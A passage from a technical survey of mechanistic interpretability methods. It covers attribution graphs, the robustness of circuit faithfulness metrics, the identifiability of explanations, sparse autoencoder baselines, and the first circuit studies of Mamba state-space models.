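where the tables W are learned in training. One feature can then do what might otherwise take a chain of similar features in successive layers, which makes the circuits shorter.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. The team built replacement models with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because it left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence. Even so, 50% agreement is too low for the replacement to be a reliable account of the original.

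For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add back the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The local replacement model's outputs then exactly match the original model's on that prompt. The two models can still work in different ways, because the added differences correct the transcoders' outputs without changing how the transcoders compute them.

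### From prompt to output in an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features in the local replacement model affect each other and the output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible output tokens. With the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, an edge's strength is the source feature's activation times a weight. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a connecting weight of 0.5 adds 1 to its target's input. The target becomes active if its total input exceeds its threshold.

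The team's introductory example asks the 18-layer model to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model answers "DAG". Researchers read the graph from the bottom up:

1. The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for those words. Three different features respond to "Digital", and the researchers group them because all that matters here is that the word starts with D.
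2. Attention heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it activates features for saying D, A or G in the right place in an acronym.
3. These activate features for "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit of "DAG". Features that respond to being inside an acronym that already starts with N help too.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of a feature group's activations in the original model and measured what changed. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as the graph predicts. But for each group, they chose the range of layers where the intervention changed the output most, so the tests may overstate how strong the connections are.

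A graph for Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 only partly predicts what happens when features are suppressed. In the graph, one pathway works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When the team suppressed features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the original tens. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, but the answer was 91. The results therefore support the broad division into pathways better than the detailed account of how the model computes the last digit.

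### What the graphs leave out

The share of the computation in error nodes varies by prompt, because the team calculates the errors separately for each one. Without error nodes, the replacement model agrees with the original model 50% of the time, which suggests that they often matter. An error node has no incoming edges, so if it strongly affects the output, the graph doesn't show where that effect came from.

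The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes to a tenth while losing 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, which still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. People then group and label the features by hand. The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked for all the cases they needed.

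Attention is a larger gap. An attention head determines where to attend and copies information from there. The graph includes the copying but takes the attention patterns as given, because its edges are simple products only if those patterns stay fixed. In the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The team suspects that its main effect is on attention patterns, which the graph can't show. The interventions also hold the patterns fixed, so they can't reveal this effect either.

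This would be a serious problem for the Mary and John sentence, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. An attribution graph of this kind could show that the model copied "Mary" to the output but not why it copied "Mary" rather than "John", which is what the study was meant to explain.

The method has spread anyway. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have replicated and extended the original work.

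### Simpler parts and automatic labels

Ameisen and colleagues say that their procedure would also work with MLP neurons in place of transcoder features. This option became more attractive in 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. Neurons need no extra training, and because they are the model's own units, a graph that includes all of them has no reconstruction error. The attention patterns would still need a separate explanation, and each neuron would need a label.

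Researchers have also begun to use AI agents for the labelling, but it is hard to tell how good the agents are. An obvious test is to ask an agent to rediscover a known circuit, but it could pass if its underlying model remembers the literature. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the Mary and John circuit, with its name movers and S-inhibition heads, and lists particular heads. The answer also contains mistakes that a real analysis should avoid. It credits the study to Anthropic, although most of its authors worked at Redwood Research, and it lists 5.8 as a standard induction head, although Wang and colleagues found that head's attention pattern too weak and unclear to count it as one of the main two. Tests on unpublished circuits would be fairer, but someone would first have to find the right answer.

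Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to find. In a weight-sparse model, training forces most of the weights to be exactly zero. A zero weight carries no information, so researchers need to follow only a few connections for each neuron. Barez and colleagues class this as interpretability by design. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI got their much smaller circuits this way. But to understand a model it has already trained, a company would still have to search through all of the model's connections.

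## How far a mechanistic explanation can be trusted

On its own, the Mary and John circuit achieves 87% of GPT-2 small's performance on the task. This figure depends on how the researchers ran the test as well as on which heads they found, so it doesn't measure the quality of the explanation alone.

### One circuit, many scores

To test a circuit, a researcher disables the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six decisions this involves: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what values to substitute; at which token positions to intervene; whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all six choices the same way.

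Miller and colleagues then retested the Mary and John circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole nodes with averages, leaving the circuit's nodes intact only at the token positions where their account needed them. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages tended to lower the score, as did ablating at every position. Some scores fell below 0%, meaning the circuit favored the wrong name. The edge result is the most awkward for Wang and colleagues' account, because they had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, and this test matches that hypothesis best.

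The circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Taking a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which shows that the circuit matches the model on average but hides that it doesn't on many individual prompts. On a few prompts, the circuit's score was in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

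A circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays shows why the choice of replacement values matters. If researchers replace all the model's activations with averages, its accuracy falls to chance, about a third. If they instead use activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, its accuracy falls to zero, because those activations supply a wrong answer as well as removing the correct information.

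The choice of replacement also explains why ACDC recovered the circuits of two handmade models perfectly with zeros but poorly with corrupted prompts. One of these models computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information, while using its value from a corrupted prompt leaves the information unchanged, so the edge belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one. When Miller and colleagues instead used the correct circuit for corrupted prompts, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered it perfectly.

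The choice of ablation is therefore part of the definition of the task. Zero ablation tests for everything the model needs to produce "Mary", including whatever it uses to determine that a name comes next. Averaging over similar sentences tests only how the model picks the name. Both tests are reasonable, but a score is hard to interpret unless the researcher specifies which one was used.

### Two circuits for XOR

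Even if everyone agreed on how to ablate a model, several circuits might pass the same test. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, a mechanistic explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

A network that computes XOR is small enough to check by hand. XOR takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a network has four hidden neurons:

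p = ReLU(A + B), q = ReLU(A + B − 1), r = ReLU(A − B), s = ReLU(B − A)

It computes y = p − 2q + r + s, and answers 1 if y is above 0.5.

| A, B | p | q | r | s | p − 2q | r + s | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we set r and s to zero, the remaining circuit still gives the right answer on all four inputs by computing "at least one, but not both". The circuit that keeps only r and s also gives the right answer on all four, but it computes "A without B, or B without A". A researcher who found only one of these circuits would miss half of the network, even though that circuit reproduces all of the network's answers.

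Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the same problem in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then ran every possible subnetwork on its own. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and required the labels to fit together from one layer to the next. The circuits had an average of 536 valid labellings each, for a total of more than 45,000.

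There are so many partly because a neuron's activation can take more than two values, and the researcher has to decide which count as 1. The neuron p in the example takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A cut between 0 and 1 makes it a detector for "at least one", and a cut between 1 and 2 makes it a detector for "both". The second cut fails here because p and q would then carry the same information, which isn't enough to compute XOR. Larger circuits are less restrictive. One circuit, from another network that Méloux and colleagues trained, has 24 valid labellings. In half of them, the first neuron computes "not both" and the second computes "neither", and in the other half these functions are swapped.

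The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, with the median number of explanations rising from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The team trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, so this is weak evidence about large models.

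These counts probably overstate the practical problem. The team required a circuit to reproduce the network's answers, but did not apply the completeness and minimality tests that Wang and colleagues used, which would probably rule out many of the 85. The completeness test would certainly catch the omission in the XOR example, since the full network still works when p and q are removed. The labels are harder to settle, and preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in these experiments.

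Whether it matters which of two accounts is right depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to steer a model may not care which account is right. But if only one account includes a check for whether anyone is watching, an auditor who wants to know whether the model makes that check needs to tell the accounts apart.

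### Causal abstraction

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Causal abstraction treats the algorithm as a simplified version of the network and requires a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables. If the mapping is right, changing an activation should have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable.

The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher patches an activation from a source input into a run on a base input, makes the corresponding swap in the proposed algorithm, and compares the two outputs. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

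Suppose the network follows the algorithm "at least one, but not both", with p storing "at least one" and q storing "both". Four base inputs and four sources give 16 swaps for each neuron. With base (0, 1) and source (0, 0), the algorithm's "at least one" becomes 0, so its output is 0. In the network, p becomes 0, but s is still 1, so y is 1 and the network outputs 1. This swap fails, and so does its mirror image with base (1, 0). The accuracy is therefore 14/16, or 87.5%, for p and 16/16 for q. If we delete r and s first, both neurons score 16/16. The interchange test on the full network thus detects the second route, which the circuit's perfect accuracy did not reveal.

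A stricter version, causal scrubbing, replaces every activation, including those of components the hypothesis ignores, with one from an input that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. On the input (0, 0), for example, we could replace r with its value from (1, 0). The network would then answer 1 instead of 0, which shows that r matters. But causal scrubbing follows every path through the model separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues think it is often impractical.

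Passing an interchange test doesn't guarantee that an explanation is unique either. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on their XOR network and found perfect mappings for both, 159 in total. They point out that interchange accuracy is a weaker criterion than full causal abstraction, which has to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any component out.

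Another objection is that causal abstraction is too easy to satisfy if the mapping can be any function, because the mapping can then do the computation itself. Suppose a network's first layer only copies A and B, and later layers compute their XOR. A researcher could define a variable X as the XOR of the two copies and propose the algorithm "output X". Replacing both copies with their values from another input makes the network give that input's answer, and replacing X does the same in the algorithm. The interchange accuracy is 100%, yet the explanation places XOR in a layer that doesn't compute it. A powerful probe causes the same problem when it learns the task itself.

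Restricting the mapping, for example to single neurons or directions, helps, but it assumes that the network stores its variables in that form, which is often what researchers want to find out. They can estimate how much the mapping contributes by running the same search on an untrained network.

### Dictionaries for untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each model. In the first, they redrew all the weights at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. The third was the model before any training. As a control, they also ran the trained model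 with each token given a new random vector every time it occurred.

The team trained Top-K autoencoders on 100 million tokens, with K set to 32. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described each feature, then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated it. The team scored these judgements on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

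For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and random models. The description scores differed more for small models, and Anthropic's 2023 study found that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. So the scores are sometimes informative, but they became less useful for larger models, which are the ones people most want to understand.

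A likely explanation is that text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most passages, and a random network preserves some of this structure. A feature that responds only to the word "bank" is easy to describe even if the network has computed nothing about banks. Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as expected if features were becoming more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and did not increase in this way.

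The result doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless. It shows that a high description score is poor evidence that training produced them. A study should therefore repeat its whole procedure on a randomised copy and report the difference:

gain from training = score on the trained model − score on the randomised copy

If a dictionary scores 0.85 on the trained model and 0.82 on a copy with randomized weights, the gain is only 0.03, even though 0.85 looks high by itself. The copy should keep the mean and variance of the original weights, because the untrained model differed from the trained one more than such a copy did on several measures, probably due to the size of its weights. If the claim is about what the layers compute, the copy should also keep the trained token vectors. Otherwise, the gain could come from those vectors rather than the layers.

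### What a proof covers

All the tests so far use a sample of inputs, and an explanation could fail on other inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to obtain a guarantee for a continuous range of activations. They prove that their procedure gives a valid upper bound on how much an autoencoder or transcoder can differ from the part of the model it replaces. Despite the title, they don't prove that interpretability must fail.

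Let f be the model's MLP, g the transcoder and H a set of activations at one layer. The two are δ-equivalent on H if

|f(h) − g(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every h in H

For an autoencoder, f(h) is h, since an autoencoder is meant to reproduce its input. The procedure carries ranges through the network instead of single values. For example, if an activation lies between 1 and 3, twice the activation minus 1 lies between 1 and 5. The error never exceeds the resulting limit, but the limit can be too high because the ranges may combine extremes that never occur together. Ladner and Althoff therefore also search H for the activation with the largest error they can find. The true worst case lies between that error and the proven limit.

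The guarantee holds only if H is a box, meaning that each coordinate varies within its own fixed range. The ranges came from versions of a sentence made by replacing words with synonyms or having a language model rephrase it. Each range runs from the smallest to the largest value of that coordinate recorded at one token. If two versions gave the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also contain (0, 1), although neither version produced it. Covering these extra activations makes the guarantee stronger but failures harder to interpret.

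Failures inside these boxes were common. The team compared the 20 most active features before and after an attack, dividing the number that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in either. With only one word replaced by a synonym, the overlap averaged 0.37 across layers for GPT-2's autoencoders, with 0.27 at the worst layer, and 0.79 for its transcoders. These figures come from points that an algorithm searched for inside the box, not from the reworded sentences themselves. In the paper's most alarming example, a request about how to culture a sample, four biological features disappeared from the eight most active ones. This also happened at a searched point, so the example doesn't establish that changing "someone" to "somebody" would have hidden those features from an auditor.

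The model itself may also cause some of the changes in features. GPT-2's predicted next token changed for 21% of the mildest rewordings, so a faithful dictionary should sometimes show different features. When Ladner and Althoff retrained an autoencoder to reduce its worst-case error, the proven limit on that error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. Yet they could guarantee survival under attack for only two or three of the 20 most active features.

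The proof also covers only one layer at a time. To cover a whole model, the possible outputs of each block would have to fit inside the box for the next. The present boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five in one example from GPT-2. It is also unclear how small δ must be for an explanation to be good enough. More fundamentally, an autoencoder can copy every activation perfectly using features that the model never uses, so even δ = 0 would not solve the problem of identifiability.

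### Shared standards

If each team chooses its own test, nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects a better method. MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues (2025), provides standard tasks for testing methods that find circuits and methods that locate an algorithm's variables. Barez and colleagues describe it as combining faithfulness scores across tasks and settings. This makes methods easier to compare, but even if every team used the same ablation, the choice of ablation would still help define the task.

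Barez and colleagues propose judging every mechanistic claim on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match real causal effects | Correlate the scores with the effects of ablation |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation covers | Count the inputs on which the components have a meaningful effect |
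| Stability | Whether the finding survives changes that shouldn't matter | Repeat with new random seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | Remove them, run them alone, and check other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people | Compare people's predictions with and without it |

Causal validity is scored on necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Suppose a model scores 4 on a task, 1 with the proposed components removed, and 3.2 with only those components active. Necessity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and sufficiency is 3.2/4 = 0.8. If removing the components also lowers two unrelated scores by 0.5 each, specificity is 3 / (3 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. The team recommends comparing necessity and sufficiency with the values for the same number of random components. It reports that a circuit typically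 explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

The team admits that its metrics are not the only possible ones, that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions may require too many resources for large studies. Its recommended baselines include random directions, individual neurons and supervised probes, but not a randomised copy of the model. Stability across seeds also does not show that an explanation is unique, since a search might find p and q in the XOR network every time and never find r and s.

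Barez and colleagues also cite calls in 2026, including papers led by Orgad and by Biderman, for falsifiable and reproducible claims in interpretability. Lan and colleagues (2026) want a shared platform where researchers can track and audit claims across papers. To make a claim falsifiable, researchers state in advance which result would count against it. "Head 9.9 is involved in naming" is hardly falsifiable, because almost any effect would support it. A falsifiable claim would be that replacing this head's output will lower the logit difference by at least 1 on new sentences, and that replacing a random head's output won't.

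### Tests for a sound study

The following tests address the failures described above. Some need only another run of existing code, while others may require too much compute for a large model.

1. Fix the model, inputs, components, metric and threshold for failure before the final test, and publish the code and all six choices about ablation.
2. Use an ablation that matches the claim, such as edges for a circuit described by edges. Repeat the test with at least one other reasonable ablation, and report the spread across individual prompts.
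3. Compare the proposed components with random sets of the same size. For claims about what training has produced, run the whole procedure on a randomised copy of the model too.
4. Swap activations between inputs and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Include swaps that should change nothing, and specify which kinds of mapping the search allowed.
5. Remove the proposed circuit from the full model and look for another that does the same job. If two algorithms fit equally well, report both, or find an intervention on which they disagree.
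6. Repeat the analysis with different seeds, settings and wordings, and report the cases that fail.
7. Predict the model's behaviour on a new kind of input, preferably something that a person who had seen only its outputs would not expect.

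## First studies of state-space models

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by where it attends, so their test cannot be applied to a model without attention. Most of the tools described so far also depend on the transformer's design. Activation patching, for example, works best if each token position has its own activations. A researcher who replaces the activation at the second "John" expects to change only what the model has computed about that word. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries all its information about earlier tokens forward in a single state, so the same edit could affect all of that information.

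Mamba, a recurrent language model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, keeps some of these properties and lacks others:

| Assumption | Tools that rely on it | Does it hold in Mamba? |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer adds its output to a residual stream | Logit lens, path patching, edge attribution patching | Yes |
| Each token position has its own activations | Patching by position | Yes in the residual stream, but the recurrent state mixes all earlier tokens |
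| Attention heads move information between positions | Attention maps, tests for induction heads | No |
| MLPs contain separate neurons | Neuron descriptions, transcoders | No, because Mamba has no separate MLPs |

### How Mamba remembers

Mamba is a state-space model. At each position t, it updates a state h and computes an output y:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

Here x_t is the input, A_t sets how much of the old state is kept, B_t sets how strongly the input enters the state, and C_t determines what the layer reads from the state. D passes the input directly to the output. Suppose the state is a single number, A is always 0.5 and B is always 1. An input of 4 followed by two zeros gives states of 4, 2 and 1. The layer keeps half of the old state at every step, regardless of the input.

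Earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C at every position. Mamba is selective, which means that it computes them from the current input. It first computes a positive step size Δ_t, and then

A_t = exp(−a Δ_t)

where a is a positive number learned in training. If a is 1, a step size of 0.01 preserves 99% of the state and a step size of 3 preserves only 5%. B_t grows with Δ_t as well, so a large step overwrites the state with the new token and a small one leaves the old contents mostly intact.

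A Mamba layer runs this recurrence on many channels in parallel. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. After the recurrence, a gate scales the result, and the layer adds it to the residual stream. Information can therefore move between positions through the convolution or the state. The state stays the same size however long the text gets, which saves memory but forces the model to compress whatever it might need later.

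### Earlier tools for recurrent models

Researchers had studied the internal workings of recurrent networks long before Mamba. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s that extracted finite-state automata from these networks. Such automata are simple machines that move between a few states by fixed rules. In 2015 and 2016, other researchers found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

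For Mamba itself, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed how to calculate something like an attention pattern. Leaving out the D term, they substituted the recurrence into itself until each output became a weighted sum of the inputs so far. The weight of input j in output i is

α_ij = C_i (A_i × … × A_{j+1}) B_j

If B and C are always 1, A₂ is 0.9 and A₃ is 0.1, the third output is 0.09x₁ + 0.1x₂ + x₃, so the third token has almost erased the first two. Unlike attention weights, these weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. Mamba also produces about a thousand times as many sets of weights as a transformer.

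Ali and colleagues averaged the patterns over channels and combined them across layers to make heatmaps, mainly for image classifiers built on Mamba. They called the results "the first set of tools for interpreting Mamba models". The heatmaps are post-hoc explanations, so they don't identify the components that perform a task. They can also be slightly misleading about position, because the x_j in the formula is the input after the convolution. A high weight on position j may therefore come from the token before it.

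Other researchers applied transformer methods directly to Mamba. According to *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Sharma and colleagues (2024) located and edited facts with ROME, which changes a fact by making a small edit to one weight matrix. Paulo and colleagues (2024) found that probes for a model's unrevealed knowledge, the tuned lens, and steering all transferred. Two other studies used linear probes to identify capabilities.

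### The first circuit study

Danielle Ensign and Adrià Garriga-Alonso published *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* in July 2024. They write that "we are the first to focus on finding circuits in Mamba", but acknowledge that other interpretability techniques had already worked on the model.

They studied mamba-370m, which has 370 million parameters and 48 layers. It was the smallest Mamba model that did well on the task, with about 96% accuracy on their prompts. The prompts had three names instead of the two in the GPT-2 small study, because the two-name version was so easy that they found its results misleading. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, and the model has to name Lucas as the recipient.

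Mamba's residual stream made part of the adaptation easy. To corrupt the connection from layer i to a later layer j, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used

patched input_j = input_j − output_i + corrupted output_i

where the last term comes from a run on a prompt with one name changed. Blocking the flow of information between tokens was harder, because it can pass through the convolution or the state. But the state gets its input from the convolution, so corrupting the convolution's input at every position contaminates both routes. This blocks only information that differs between the two prompts.

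Layers 0 and 39, counting from zero, stood out as important both when the researchers corrupted the inputs to individual layers and when they zeroed the outputs of whole layers. The researchers then looked for the layers where information must move between tokens. They corrupted this movement in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time, each time choosing the layer that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set they found this way, but layer 0 was missing from 82% of them. Layer 0 therefore seems to matter mostly for processing each token separately.

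In layer 39, each name enters the state one token late, at the position after the name. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have moved the names. The researchers separately patched the parts of the convolution that read the current token and each earlier one. The large effect came from patching the part that reads the previous token, so the shift happens in layer 39.

They used this finding to change the model's answer. For each name in each of the five positions where names occur, they averaged 50 to 100 of the vectors that entered layer 39's recurrence one token after the name. They then subtracted the average for the name in the prompt and added the average for another name. After this change, the model preferred the intended answer more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that layer 39 represents names as directions that one can add and subtract.

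An average from any of the first three places also worked well in the other two, but not in the fourth or fifth place, where a name occurs for the second time. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso argue that the convolution can't explain this, because in practice it reaches back only two tokens and can't distinguish the third name from the fifth. (It should reach back three, but the weights for the earliest token are always zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code.) Some layer before 39 must therefore mark repeated names, but the researchers did not find out how.

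The researchers' automated search used a version of edge attribution patching that scores each connection separately at each token position. The search confirmed that layer 39 sends its useful output almost entirely to the last token, where the model answers. Cutting all of that layer's other outgoing connections lowered the circuit's accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. In a version without token positions, the researchers used ACDC to prune within the layers, and the remaining circuit had 88% accuracy on new prompts.

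These scores are respectable, but the circuit explains much less than the one for GPT-2 small, in which every class of head has a known role. Nearly every layer before layer 39 connects to layer 39 for every name, and most of those connections have no description. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also do not explain why the names shift by one position, what layer 15 does, or how the layers after 39 turn the result into a word. They conclude that they have "initial evidence" that circuit tools work well on Mamba. That seems right for locating important components, but the harder job of explaining what those components do is mostly unfinished.

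### Do Mamba and transformers learn the same features?

Olah and colleagues' universality hypothesis predicts that different networks learn similar features and circuits. Wang, Ge and colleagues tested this in *Towards Universality* (October 2024) by comparing Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer. The two models have the same tokenizer, training data and residual stream width, so fewer differences besides architecture can affect the result.

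The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer of both models, each with 24,576 features. They ran a million tokens of text through the models and recorded when each feature was active. For each Pythia feature, they then searched all of Mamba's features for the one whose activity correlated with it most strongly:

best match for feature i = max over j of corr(Pythia feature i, Mamba feature j)

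A correlation of 1 means that the two features' activations rise and fall in proportion. Even identical models might not reach an average of 1, because autoencoders trained from different seeds can learn different features. The team therefore made two further comparisons to estimate the best score one could expect:

| Compared with Pythia-160M | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same model, with newly trained autoencoders | 0.81 |
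| Another Pythia model, trained from a different seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |

On this measure, changing the architecture makes hardly more difference than retraining the same architecture with a different random seed. Matching features also tend to occur at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 5 of Pythia's 12 layers usually matches one around layer 10 of Mamba's 24. Individual neurons in the two models showed almost no similarity. The team repeated the experiment on RWKV, another recurrent language model, and got slightly lower scores.

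The 0.74 may overstate how similar Mamba's learned features are to Pythia's. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each search for a match had twice as many candidates as the search in the second Pythia model, which probably raised the score a little. More seriously, most of the near-perfect matches are simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Heap and colleagues found that even transformers with random weights have many single-token features, so some of the similarity may come from the text rather than from what the models learned. Comparing Pythia with a randomised Mamba would have shown how much, but Wang, Ge and colleagues did not do this.

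### Induction without attention heads

Wang, Ge and colleagues also asked how Mamba completes the sequence A B … A with B. Transformers do this with a previous-token head and an induction head, neither of which Mamba has.

They traced the mechanism with path patching, using random sequences in which the two A's were 8 to 128 tokens apart:

1. They replaced each layer's state just before the second A with the state from a sequence in which a different token followed the first A. Doing this at layer 17 lowered B's logit by 8 to 10. Layer 20 had a much smaller effect, and most other layers had almost none.
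2. They patched the inputs to layer 17's state one position at a time. Only the input one position after B mattered.
3. They patched what the convolution receives at that point. Changing either A or B had a large effect.

The convolution therefore joins A and B and writes both into the state one token after B. At the second A, the model presumably uses A to retrieve B. The team concludes that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, with what they call an "off-by-one" difference in where Mamba stores the information. Their patches support the claim about storage well but don't test the retrieval step in the same detail. The team also acknowledges that it has not measured how similar the circuits are.

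The off-by-one pattern is probably the most solid finding about Mamba so far. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had already found it in a larger model on a different task, and Wang, Ge and colleagues saw it in indirect object identification too. The October 2024 version of their paper doesn't cite the earlier study, so the two teams seem to have discovered the pattern independently. Neither team can explain it, since Mamba could in principle write a token into the state without the delay.

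### Similar activity, different function

In February 2026, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues published results that appeared to contradict the evidence for universality. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, they compared Mamba with a transformer and reported an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of 0.23. They also reported that only 5% of features are transferable between the two architectures.

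The high and low figures can both be correct. Suppose two models each have a feature that is active on the word "bank", but ablating it changes the next word in only one of them. The features would match perfectly in the 2024 study, which measured only when features are active, even though their functions differ. The study's 0.74 is therefore comparable at most to the 0.78 and has little bearing on the 0.23.

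It is difficult to know how much weight to give the 0.23, though. Mohan and colleagues report it in a short paragraph of an appendix, which doesn't explain how they calculated it or what makes a feature transferable. Their main text does define a universality score,

U = μ / (1 + σ²)

where μ is the average of some measurement across inputs and σ² is its variance. But this score measures how consistent one quantity is across inputs, so it can't by itself compare the functions of features in two models.

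The studies also used different models and autoencoders. Mohan and colleagues compared Mamba with GPT-2 small, which was trained on different data, so differences between the two models may not come from their architectures. Their autoencoder compresses 768 dimensions into 230, whereas the one in the 2024 study expands 768 dimensions into 24,576 features. They describe theirs as a compact summary of the activations rather than a large dictionary of features that each have one meaning. The two studies therefore use "features" for different kinds of object, and the percentages of matching features they report need not agree.

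To get more direct evidence about function, the researchers also ablated parts of each model's activations and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the right answer a higher probability. In Mamba, perplexity rose for all nine kinds of fact they tested, with increases ranging from 46% for continents to 475% for capitals. In GPT-2, it fell for seven of the nine. This could mean that Mamba stores facts in fewer places, or that the researchers ablated parts that GPT-2 doesn't use for facts.

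Mohan and colleagues mainly aimed to improve Mamba. They identified a bottleneck at layer 20 of Mamba-130M, where they think the model forces varied information through few parameters. They selected activations there that vary strongly with the input and whose removal harms predictions, or at least does not improve them much, and multiplied these activations by 5 or 2. They applied the same procedure to other state-space models and report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. In mamba-370m, they place the bottleneck at layer 40. This is one layer after Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's layer 39, or the same layer if Mohan and colleagues counted from one.

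That agreement is encouraging, but some of the reported gains are hard to reconcile. For Mamba, the average improvement is given as 23.32% and the largest as 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. An average can't exceed the largest value, so either the figures use different scales or one of them is wrong. In a separate table, steering at layer 20 leaves IFEval accuracy unchanged at 72.5%.

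### A circuit that depends on how you look

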